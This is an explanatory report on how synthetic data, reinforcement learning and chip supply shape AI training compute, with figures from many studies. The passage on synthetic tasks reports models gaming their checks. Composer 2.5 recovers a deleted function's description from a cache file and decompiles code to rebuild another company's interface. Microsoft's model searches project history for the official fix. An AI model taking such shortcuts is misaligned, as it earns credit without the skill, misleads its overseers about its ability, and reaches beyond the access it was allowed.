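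With *checked solutions*, a model attempts a problem many times and a program keeps only the attempts that pass a test. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) gives the example of STaR, which trains a model on its own verified solutions. The checker adds information that the model didn't have. If one attempt in eight is right, learning that a particular attempt passed provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. This approach works only where a program can check the answer, mainly in mathematics and code, and is closely related to reinforcement learning.

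### Rewording compared with repetition

Moonshot's researchers tested whether rewording beats showing a model the same text again. As they describe in *Kimi K2*, they took a partly trained version of the model, trained it further on wiki text in three ways, and then gave it SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One reworded version | 10 | 27.39% |
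| Ten reworded versions | 1 | 28.94% |

A model trained on ten different rewordings of the text scored 5.2 points higher than one trained ten times on the original. Rewording the text once and training on that version ten times accounted for 3.6 of those points, and using ten different rewordings instead added only 1.6. So presenting the text better seems to have mattered more than varying it. Moonshot gives no error range, and chance could account for part of the 1.6-point gain.

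The experiment assumes that the reworded text is still true. Moonshot's team rewrote long documents in pieces to avoid losing content, and compared the meaning of each new passage with its source. The experiment also didn't include a run on an equal amount of fresh text, so it doesn't show how much new writing a reworded copy replaces. In the real training run, Moonshot reworded each body of text at most twice. It lists avoiding factual errors, avoiding unintended toxicity and scaling to very large datasets as unsolved problems.

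### How much human text rewording can replace

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, estimated how much extra human text synthetic rewrites can replace, on a very small scale. They trained a 300-million-parameter model as well as they could on 200 million tokens of web text (164,000 documents), using several passes and strong weight decay. Its loss was 3.55. Then they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite every document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, and mixed these versions into the training data. The loss on ordinary web text fell to 3.41. They estimate that they would have needed 1.48 times as much human text to reach that loss without the rewrites.

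The gain had nearly levelled off at 32 versions of each document when the versions were shuffled among other documents. Joining all the versions of one document into a single long "megadoc", with the original last, increased the gain. It was larger still when the writer model instead inserted a short explanation at 32 points in each document of how the next part follows from what came before.

| Method | Tokens written | Worth of the human text | Tokens written per token gained |
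|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewordings | 3.7 billion | 1.48-fold | 39 |
| Joined rewordings | 3.7 billion | 1.64-fold | 29 |
| Inserted explanations | 2.2 billion | 1.80-fold | 14 |

The last column shows how many model-written tokens it took to help as much as one token of fresh human text. These ratios are high, but the gains come on top of those from repeating data.

The main doubt is whether Llama, which had learned from trillions of tokens, passed on knowledge that the 200 million tokens didn't contain. Kim and colleagues accept that this is possible, especially with the inserted explanations. They expect the gains to remain if the model writing the synthetic text is trained on the same data as the student model that learns from it, partly because more capable student models gained more from the synthetic text in their tests. But they couldn't test this directly, because a model trained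 on only 200 million tokens can't follow an instruction to rewrite text.

### The best share of synthetic text

The largest controlled study is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Meta and Virginia Tech trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed web text with either reworded web pages or textbooks that a model had written from scratch.

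Reworded text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Mixtures did best. With one third reworded text and two thirds web text, models reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of reworded text was around 30 percent, but this figure is rough because the search had no point between 20 and 50 percent. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 percent in the smaller runs and rose with scale.

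The speed-up is probably larger than a frontier developer would get, because the web text was unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewriting a messy page cleans it up, and a good filter would have provided some of that benefit without any synthetic text.

Larger models gained less from generated text. When the researchers kept the model at 1 billion parameters and increased the data, a mixture with two thirds reworded text did slightly better than one with a third. When they kept the data at 50 billion tokens and increased the model size, the two-thirds mixture did slightly worse, and the advantage of adding textbooks shrank. Purely reworded text fell behind web text in the projections for larger models. These projections extend to 400 billion parameters, but the experiments stopped at 3 billion, so the projections are suggestive at best.

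DatologyAI found no such decline. It compared BeyondWeb, its own collection of reworded text, with RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web dataset, on 14 benchmarks:

| Model size | Training tokens | RedPajama | BeyondWeb | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 50.7% | 57.4% | 6.7 |
| 3 billion | 180 billion | 53.5% | 60.8% | 7.3 |
| 8 billion | 180 billion | 56.6% | 63.7% | 7.1 |

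DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reworded pages from a better-filtered source than RedPajama, so part of the gain comes from the choice of pages. Its lead over Nvidia's synthetic data, which also started from well-chosen pages, was only 2 to 3 points and didn't shrink steadily with model size. The two studies may disagree because one measured how well models predict varied text and the other measured test scores, which rewording text in a question-and-answer style could raise directly.

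Both groups found that the model that rewords the text needn't be large, so rewording takes little compute. In Kang and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better and was sometimes worse. DatologyAI saw only marginal gains above 3 billion parameters.

### Ten trillion synthetic tokens

*K2-Horizon* uses far more synthetic data than these experiments. Four of its six models trained on a 22-trillion-token corpus, of which about 10 trillion tokens are synthetic. The synthetic data includes 1.2 trillion tokens of worked solutions to mathematics problems and about 2 trillion tokens of study guides and dialogues that a model made from such solutions. The largest part, 3.2 trillion tokens, consists of plans, arguments and other texts that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote after reading eight web documents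 retrieved for each question. These texts mix writing from scratch with rewording, since the model could draw on both the documents and what it had learned in training.

The team checked almost none of this for correctness. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict checking would discard those steps and make the data less varied. One exception is a set of 44 billion tokens of responses to instructions such as "use this word five times", where a program could verify each answer. So most of the worked solutions contain only information from the model that wrote them, with none added by a checker.

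The team's main worry was that the synthetic data would lack variety, and in two cases it did. GPT-OSS ended 73 percent of the programming tasks it wrote with "Good luck!", which the team had to remove. In a later stage of training, every synthetic coding session kept its files in a folder called /workspace. The trained model kept looking for that folder where it didn't exist, and its pass rate fell by 40 percent on tasks that didn't name the folder.

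To choose the mixture, the team compared three candidates. For each, it trained 33 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted curves to their losses, and used a second set of fits to turn predicted losses into scores on 13 benchmarks for a model of about 31 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. Adding up the categories that are mostly synthetic shows a pattern:

| Mixture | Mostly synthetic categories | Measured score, 1.5 billion parameters | Predicted score, 31 billion parameters |
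|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 45% | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| Mathematics-heavy | 59% | between the other two | 56.7 |
| Instruction-heavy | 62% | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The mixture with the most synthetic text was best for the small model, but the team predicted it would be worst for the large one, so they used versions of the web-heavy mixture. The prediction agrees with Kang's finding that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. But it extrapolates to a model about 20 times the size of the largest in the fits and to 340 times as much data, and the mixtures it compares differ by two points. No one has tested it with a full-size run on the instruction-heavy mixture.

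The true synthetic shares are also higher than the table shows, because the "web" category includes pages that models had reworded. Even 45 percent is well above the 30 percent that Kang's group recommends for reworded text, and above the 20 percent that *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* gives as the usual maximum in earlier successes. K2-Horizon's models are competitive with other open models of their size, so a share that high can work, but it is unknown how they would have done with less synthetic data.

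### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is *model collapse*. Kang and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who studied what happens when each model trains on the previous model's output. Each model trains on only a finite sample of what the previous one could write, so rare things go missing. A phrase that turns up once in a million sentences has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million. If it is absent, the next model never learns it and can't reproduce it in the data for later models. Common phrases take its place, and the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

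The usual reply is that developers don't throw the human text away. A toy case shows how much this matters. Suppose each generation only has to estimate an average, and one batch of human data gives an estimate with error variance v. If each generation learns only from a batch produced by the last, every generation adds a new error of the same size, and after n generations the variance is n × v. If developers instead keep every batch, starting with the human one, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, and its error counts for only 1/n. The variance becomes

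v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.64v. After ten generations the error variance is 10v in one case and 1.55v in the other.

The reply is right about collapse, but it shows less than people sometimes think. Even when human text is kept, the variance is higher than the v that human data alone would give. Keeping human text stops the damage from growing, but any improvement has to come from another source, such as a checker, a better-informed writer or a clearer presentation.

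The studies differ in their assumptions. Shumailov's group assumed many generations of models trained on their own output. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues later argued on theoretical grounds that a single generation is enough to do harm, and that even 1 percent synthetic text can cause collapse. They tested the 1 percent claim with a 124-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. Kang's group also studied one generation, but used a separate model to write the synthetic text and had plenty of human web text. It found no sign of collapse with reworded text, though the vocabulary was slightly narrower. The textbook mixtures did show losses of the kind the theory predicts, especially with little data.

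None of this tests the situation developers are now in. GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote much of K2-Horizon's corpus, and text from K2-Horizon's models may end up in another developer's corpus. That would be a chain of several generations, with models from different companies and human text kept in the data. This is closer to the harmless case than to the harmful one, but the habit of looking in /workspace shows how easily one model's quirks pass to models trained on its text.

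### Why Microsoft keeps it out

Microsoft AI kept model-written text out of MAI-Base-1's pre-training on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". The company concedes that a model gains abilities faster by imitating another model, but thinks those abilities are less robust and harder to steer, which would limit how much reinforcement learning could later improve the model. It also wants simple training recipes and data whose origin it can vouch for to business customers.

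Its data experiments offer another reason for this policy, although the company doesn't link the two. Repetitive text became less useful as the company's models grew, and synthetic text produced at scale is prone to repetition.

Microsoft still built a strong model under this policy. After reinforcement learning, MAI-Thinking-1 scores 94.5 percent on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The largest K2-Horizon model, which was trained on vast numbers of worked solutions, scored 92.5 percent before reinforcement learning. The test conditions differ, but the comparison suggests that synthetic solutions mostly move the learning to an earlier stage. Microsoft judges that "inherited" ability is harder to build on, but these scores can't confirm or refute that. The policy also suits Microsoft because it had more human text than it used, and a developer with a fifth as much might decide differently.

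### What the writing costs

Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it about 6. Let W be the writer's active parameters, N those of the model being trained, k the share of the written tokens that the developer keeps, and e the number of training passes over them. Then

compute for writing / compute for training = W / (3 × N × k × e)

The two are equal when W = 3Nke. With one training pass, some typical cases are:

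| Writer | Model being trained | Share kept | Writing / training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (about 5 billion active) | K2-Horizon 32B | all | 0.05 |
| Same size as the trained model | any | all | 0.33 |
| Same size as the trained model | any | one third | 1 |
| Same size as the trained model | any | one twentieth | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 300 million (Kim and colleagues) | all | 8.9 |

Writing all 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's synthetic tokens with GPT-OSS would have taken about 10²³ FLOP. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them took about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the team spread the compute used for writing over six models. That compute depends heavily on the size of the model that writes the text. Qwen3-32B, a dense model, wrote 800 billion tokens of mathematics using about 5 × 10²² FLOP, more than GPT-OSS needed to write four times as much text.

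Those figures leave out the compute used to read source material and to generate any reasoning that the developer discards. Reading also takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Eight average web documents total roughly 7,000 tokens, and the texts that GPT-OSS based on them average about 2,900, so reading probably took more compute than writing. In K2-Horizon's instruction data, the median response is 465 tokens long and the median reasoning before it is 3,600. The team kept both, but a developer who kept only the responses would discard nearly nine tenths of the generated tokens. If the writer were as large as the trained model, generating the data would then take about three times as much compute as training on the responses.

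Generating data therefore takes about as much compute as training when developers discard most of the output, as they must when they keep only correct solutions to difficult problems. Rewording existing text takes only a small share of the compute at frontier scale, because a small model can do it and developers can keep most of the output. The extra compute goes mostly into training on the reworded text.

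Kim's best method can be used to estimate roughly how much compute that could use. Applied to 20 trillion human tokens, it would produce about 220 trillion tokens of inserted explanations. An 8-billion-parameter model would use about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write them. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on them once would take 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 11 times as much as a single pass over the human text. If the 1.8-fold gain held, the developer would gain the equivalent of 16 trillion fresh tokens using about a quarter of Grok 4's estimated compute. But the gain may not hold, because the dataset would be 100,000 times larger than the one in the experiment, and the model writing the explanations would be far weaker than the model trained on them.

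## How much compute can reinforcement learning absorb?

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and learns from both the good and the bad ones, so training can use almost any amount of compute. At least one company, the coding-tool maker Cursor, has already used more compute for post-training than went into pre-training its base model. It is less certain how much of that compute is useful. The gains seem to level off for a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, so a developer who wants to keep adding compute needs harder tasks, longer attempts or a bigger model.

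### How one update works

In reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model might write 16 attempts, and a program scores each one 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. The changed model writes the next attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically used batches of 48 problems with 16 attempts at each.

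Apart from the problems and their answers, none of this needs human text, and the model stays the same size.

If all the attempts at a problem get the same score, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of p and G attempts, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Hard problems need many attempts. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, there is an 85 percent chance that 16 attempts will all fail and the problem will be wasted, but only a 28 percent chance with 128 attempts. Microsoft AI has its model make 16 attempts first, and continues to the full 128 only if between 5 and 80 percent of those 16 succeed.

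The number of tokens in a run is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each, times the length of an attempt, times the passes over the tasks. At 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token (2 to write it and 6 to learn from it), two single-pass runs with a model like Kimi K2 would compare like this:

| | Small run | Larger run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10-fold |
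| Attempts per task | 16 | 128 | 8-fold |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5-fold |
| Total tokens | 1.6 billion | 640 billion | 400-fold |
| Compute | 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 400-fold |
| Relative to Kimi K2's pre-training | 0.01% | 5.5% | 400-fold |

Eighteen passes over the larger set would take as much compute as the pre-training did.

Checking a model's attempts can add to the compute used in training. A program that compares answers needs almost none, but a model that judges each step of an attempt uses compute of its own while giving the model being trained more to learn from, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out. Tasks that involve using a computer also need a safe place to run. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million temporary virtual machines for training and testing Kimi K3.

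Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, since much of the work is generating text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. At those rates, each FLOP of reinforcement learning takes about twice as much chip time as one of pre-training, so reinforcement learning's share of chip-hours is larger than its share of operations.

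### Its share of training compute since 2024

OpenAI has never published how much reinforcement learning it used to train o1, its first reasoning model. When it announced o3, it showed a chart in which the final o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1, an increase that took about four months. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that the chart almost certainly shows reinforcement learning compute alone. The earliest version of o1 shown had about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25 percent on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A model could hardly have done so with that little compute in total.

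Other developers have given enough detail for rough comparisons:

| Model | Compared with pre-training | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | under 0.01% | reinforcement learning, outside estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1% | reinforcement learning, from published chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.75% | reinforcement learning, apparently in chip-hours |
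| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 20% | reinforcement learning, outside estimate |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | over 100% | all post-training, company statement |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | about 570% | all training added to the base model, from a launch graphic |

The low figures at the top for the Microsoft and Nvidia models are a poor guide to frontier models, because both first learned to reason by imitating other reasoning models' output.

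Estimates of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning conflict. Erdil's estimate, which Epoch AI uses, is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20 percent of pre-training, based on 2 trillion generated tokens. But Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's own figure of 100,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a closely related model. At 5 to 20 percent utilization, that is only 2 to 7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1 to 2 percent of pre-training. Even at 20 percent utilization, Erdil's figure would have required more than 800,000 GPU-hours. Unless R1 needed far more compute than R1-Zero, Erdil's estimate is much too high.

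Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute increased from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4 by a similar factor to the increase from o1 to o3. They give no absolute amount, and the estimates of total training compute for the two Grok models are too uncertain for the difference between them to be informative.

The clearest recent disclosures come from Cursor, which builds on other developers' models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for Composer 1, on the same base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor's launch graphic put about 85 percent of Composer 2.5's total compute in the training Cursor added to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, or 5.7 times as much as went into the base model. An unknown part of the added training was probably more pre-training on code, as it was for Composer 2.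 If Cursor measured compute in chip-hours, and most of the added training was reinforcement learning, the added training's share of total operations would be nearer 75 percent.

Microsoft AI's 2026 model MAI-Thinking-1 probably used much less compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. The company gives no total for reinforcement learning, but it caps each training step at 12,000 attempts. If we guess that the longest run took 5,000 steps and that attempts averaged 20,000 tokens, learning from them took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5 percent of pre-training compute. This estimate leaves out discarded attempts and the other two main runs, but even several times as much would be well below the pre-training compute.

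### Why the growth had to slow

Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every few months adds little to total training compute only while reinforcement learning is a small share of it. When reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9 percent, but when it uses as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in reinforcement learning compute would therefore slow to the rate of training compute as a whole, which was then about fourfold a year.

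If reinforcement learning compute started at the 6 × 10²³ FLOP estimated for R1 in January 2025 and grew tenfold every three to five months, it would have matched Grok 3's total training compute after 9 to 14 months. Epoch expected the two to converge by about 2026. If R1 used only a tenth of that estimate, convergence would come three to five months later.

Cursor's models have followed this path. After the 20-fold jump to Composer 1.5, post-training already used more compute than the base model's pre-training, so further growth had to come from more total compute. Cursor reached that point early because its base models were small by frontier standards. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company and SpaceXAI are now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

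The evidence from the largest laboratories is indirect. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), attributes the major gains of late 2025 to growing reinforcement learning compute. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less total compute, which was possible only while post-training still used little compute. None of the leading closed developers has published the share of compute that went to reinforcement learning for a 2026 model, so Epoch's date can't be checked for the models that matter most. The argument itself is hard to dispute, because reinforcement learning compute can't grow faster than total training compute indefinitely.

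### Straight lines and ceilings

What the extra compute buys is in dispute partly because researchers fit different curves to it. Khatri and colleagues use one that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

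The longest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted performance in the second half. The run took very roughly 10²³ FLOP, thousands of times less than Grok 4's estimated total training compute.

Microsoft AI, by contrast, reports close to *log-linear* gains over thousands of steps, meaning each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Meta reports the same for the training scores of its Muse Spark model.

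These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. The table takes B = 2, which is close to the value for the best recipe that Khatri's group found, and gives the share of the possible gain that each kind of curve predicts:

| Compute | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Half of M | 20% | 20% |
| M | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × M | 80% | 80% |
| 4 × M | 94% | 110% |
| 8 × M | 98% | 140% |

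Over a fourfold range of compute, the two differ by at most two percentage points, so a developer whose run ends at 2 × M could report a straight line in good faith. Beyond that range, they separate quickly.

To test this on real runs, Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Afterwards, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off. Neither this study nor Khatri's extrapolated much beyond a doubling of compute, so they provide little evidence about what a further tenfold increase would bring.

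The ceiling also depends on the training set-up. In Khatri's experiments, carrying out the model's last calculation at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Raising the limit on generation from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but lifted the ceiling, and so did larger batches. Microsoft AI kept making changes of this kind during training. It repeatedly doubled the limit on each attempt, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and switched to improved base models. Its straight line may be a series of curves, each starting to flatten when the next change raised the ceiling.

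Any score with a maximum must eventually level off, even if the model's ability keeps improving. MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97 percent on AIME 2025, so it can gain at most 3 more percentage points on that test.

A bigger model also raises the ceiling on performance. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, overtook the final performance of Khatri's 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Better pre-training seems to help in the same way. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) reports that lowering the model's pre-training loss improved its later results in reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a law for how pre-training compute changes the learning curve in later reinforcement learning. So even a developer with plenty of compute for reinforcement learning has reason to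 want a larger model trained on more data.

### How little each attempt teaches

The main theoretical objection is that reinforcement learning gets very little information from each operation. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that it gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

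A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, and it does so only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p the information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.47 bits at 10 percent and 0.08 bits at 1 percent. In pre-training, every token is a small test. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.98, each token carries about 2.9 bits that the model failed to predict, so 10,000 tokens of text carry 29,000 bits. An attempt of the same length yields one bit at best and takes a third more compute. Per FLOP, pre-training comes out about 38,000 times ahead.

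That comparison overstates pre-training's advantage, because most of the 2.9 bits is randomness that no model could learn. More parameters or data could remove only about 0.2 bits of loss per token, and counting only those bits reduces the advantage to a factor of roughly 3,000. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a proof works is probably more useful to a mathematics model than knowing which synonym an author chose.

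A constant handicap, however large, means that the same gains start at a higher level of compute, but it doesn't flatten the returns to extra compute on a logarithmic scale. Returns get worse if the handicap grows, and it does grow as attempts get longer. In Cursor's training, attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one score at the end does little to identify which of several hundred actions was the mistake.

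Cursor partly addresses this by giving feedback at the point where the model went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint there reminding it of the available tools, and works out how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This gives a signal on many tokens instead of one score for the whole attempt, but someone has to know what the hint should be. Cursor doesn't report how much compute the method saved.

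### Tasks and checkers as the new scarce data

Reinforcement learning needs problems that the model can sometimes solve but not always, with a reliable way to check the result. Microsoft AI gathered more than 5 million problems in science, mathematics and related subjects, but only about 550,000 were in the most challenging portion. For software engineering it began with changes that programmers had proposed to public projects, and lost nearly all of them on the way:

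| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Proposed code changes on GitHub | 102 million |
| Accepted, small enough, with tests and a linked problem report | 4.87 million |
| An AI agent could build a working copy of the software | 2.08 million |
| The tests told a fix from a failure | 745,452 |
| The task passed repeated checks | 265,617 |

Only one proposed change in 384 became a usable task, but each task can absorb far more compute than a page of text. With 128 attempts at each task and 100,000 tokens per attempt, one pass over the 265,617 tasks would take MAI-Thinking-1 about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 13 percent of its pre-training compute. If training compute grows 5-fold in a year while the length of attempts and the number of attempts per task both double, the number of tasks has to grow by only a quarter to keep up.

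The more serious problem is that a model learns little from tasks it can already solve. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. It ended up with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. This method needs existing software but little new human writing.

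Models can earn credit on synthetic tasks without using the skill the tasks are meant to teach. Composer 2.5, for example, recovered the description of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and decompiled code to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Microsoft AI found its model searching a project's history for the official fix, and had to remove every later version from the files. More capable models are better at finding such shortcuts, so the checkers have to improve too.

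People still supply much of the data, but in another form. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

### Gains outside checkable work

A shortage of tasks outside mathematics matters because training on mathematics does not reliably improve models in other fields. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but not with everything else.

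Microsoft AI found that including science and mathematics problems in training improved its model's results on long programming and tool-use tasks, but training on those tasks neither helped nor harmed the model's results in science and mathematics.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes a model more reliable at using the abilities it already has. Cheng's group gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, the trained model was more likely than its base model to succeed on one attempt, but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024. This suggests that training had made some rare but useful approaches even rarer.

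On a planning puzzle that the base model almost never solved, however, Qwen improved on both measures, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Across a range of tests, about an eighth of the trained model's answers used a method that the base model had not used in 16 attempts. Neither result settles whether reinforcement learning taught the model anything new, since a method missing from 16 attempts might appear in a thousand. If reinforcement learning mainly picks out what the base model can already do, pre-training largely limits what it can achieve.

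Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose results a program can't check. Microsoft AI trained one version of its model for helpfulness and safety, and uses AI judges and trained scoring models where it has no exact test. Epoch AI said it was highly uncertain how well this kind of training would generalise beyond mathematics and code.

### Did training or answering improve the models?

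Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best score among models without reasoning rose 6 points a year.

The higher rate showed no sign of slowing by mid-2026. The best score went up 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, which is 15 points a year. Epoch AI had suggested that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had caught up with total training compute. Either reinforcement learning hadn't caught up at the frontier or other improvements made up for the slowdown.

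The extra 8 points a year can't be credited to reinforcement learning compute alone, because reasoning models also write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the index records only the score. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and R1, which was built on it and released less than four weeks later, scores 139.7. R1 needed only a small amount of extra training but uses far more compute per answer, so the 6.6-point gain comes from both. OpenAI's Pro versions of GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 use more compute per answer than the ordinary versions and score about 2 to 3 points higher, although the error ranges overlap.

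The training method had changed too. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to a new algorithm rather than to much more training compute. The two groups also cover different years. The list of record-setting models without reasoning runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so better data and methods since then have helped only the reasoning models.

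The measured speedup also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. It found no speedup on the fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. There was little data from before reasoning models, though, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

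One OpenAI chart separates reinforcement learning compute from the compute used for each answer, for o1 on AIME. Using 100 times as much compute for each answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord reads the second slope as half the first, so matching the larger gain through training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. In *How well does RL scale?*, he finds a similar pattern in later models. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

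Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many of the gains depend on longer answers but doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, and the slopes are estimated from a few points. Methods have also improved. In Khatri's tests, the best recipe's curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of an older recipe from DeepSeek.

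Long answers also get cheaper, according to the reply. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

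## Can training compute keep growing at this pace?

Training compute for the largest models has grown 5-fold a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer and putting a larger share of the world's chips into each run. By the estimates below, this could sustain the 5-fold rate until some time between 2028 and 2030. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, and electricity or finance may slow it sooner.

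### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A run's compute depends mainly on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long it lasts. Epoch AI estimated how fast each of these has grown since 2018 among models in the ten largest of their time:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
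| Length of run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three growth rates multiply, so each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms. For the number of chips, that is 0.52 (the logarithm of 1.69) divided by 1.29, or 40 percent. Among only the five largest models, the share was 48 percent. Together, the three rates give 3.6-fold growth, a little below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack one of the figures. Better utilization may have added about 10 percent a year, but only 22 models had an estimate of utilization.

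More chips, faster chips and longer training can contribute to compute growth in different proportions. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, longer training contributed least. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 are 70,000 H100s and 128 days, and an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100. These figures imply that GPT-4.5 used about 11 times the compute, from 2.8 times as many chips, each about three times as fast, running for 1.3 times as long.

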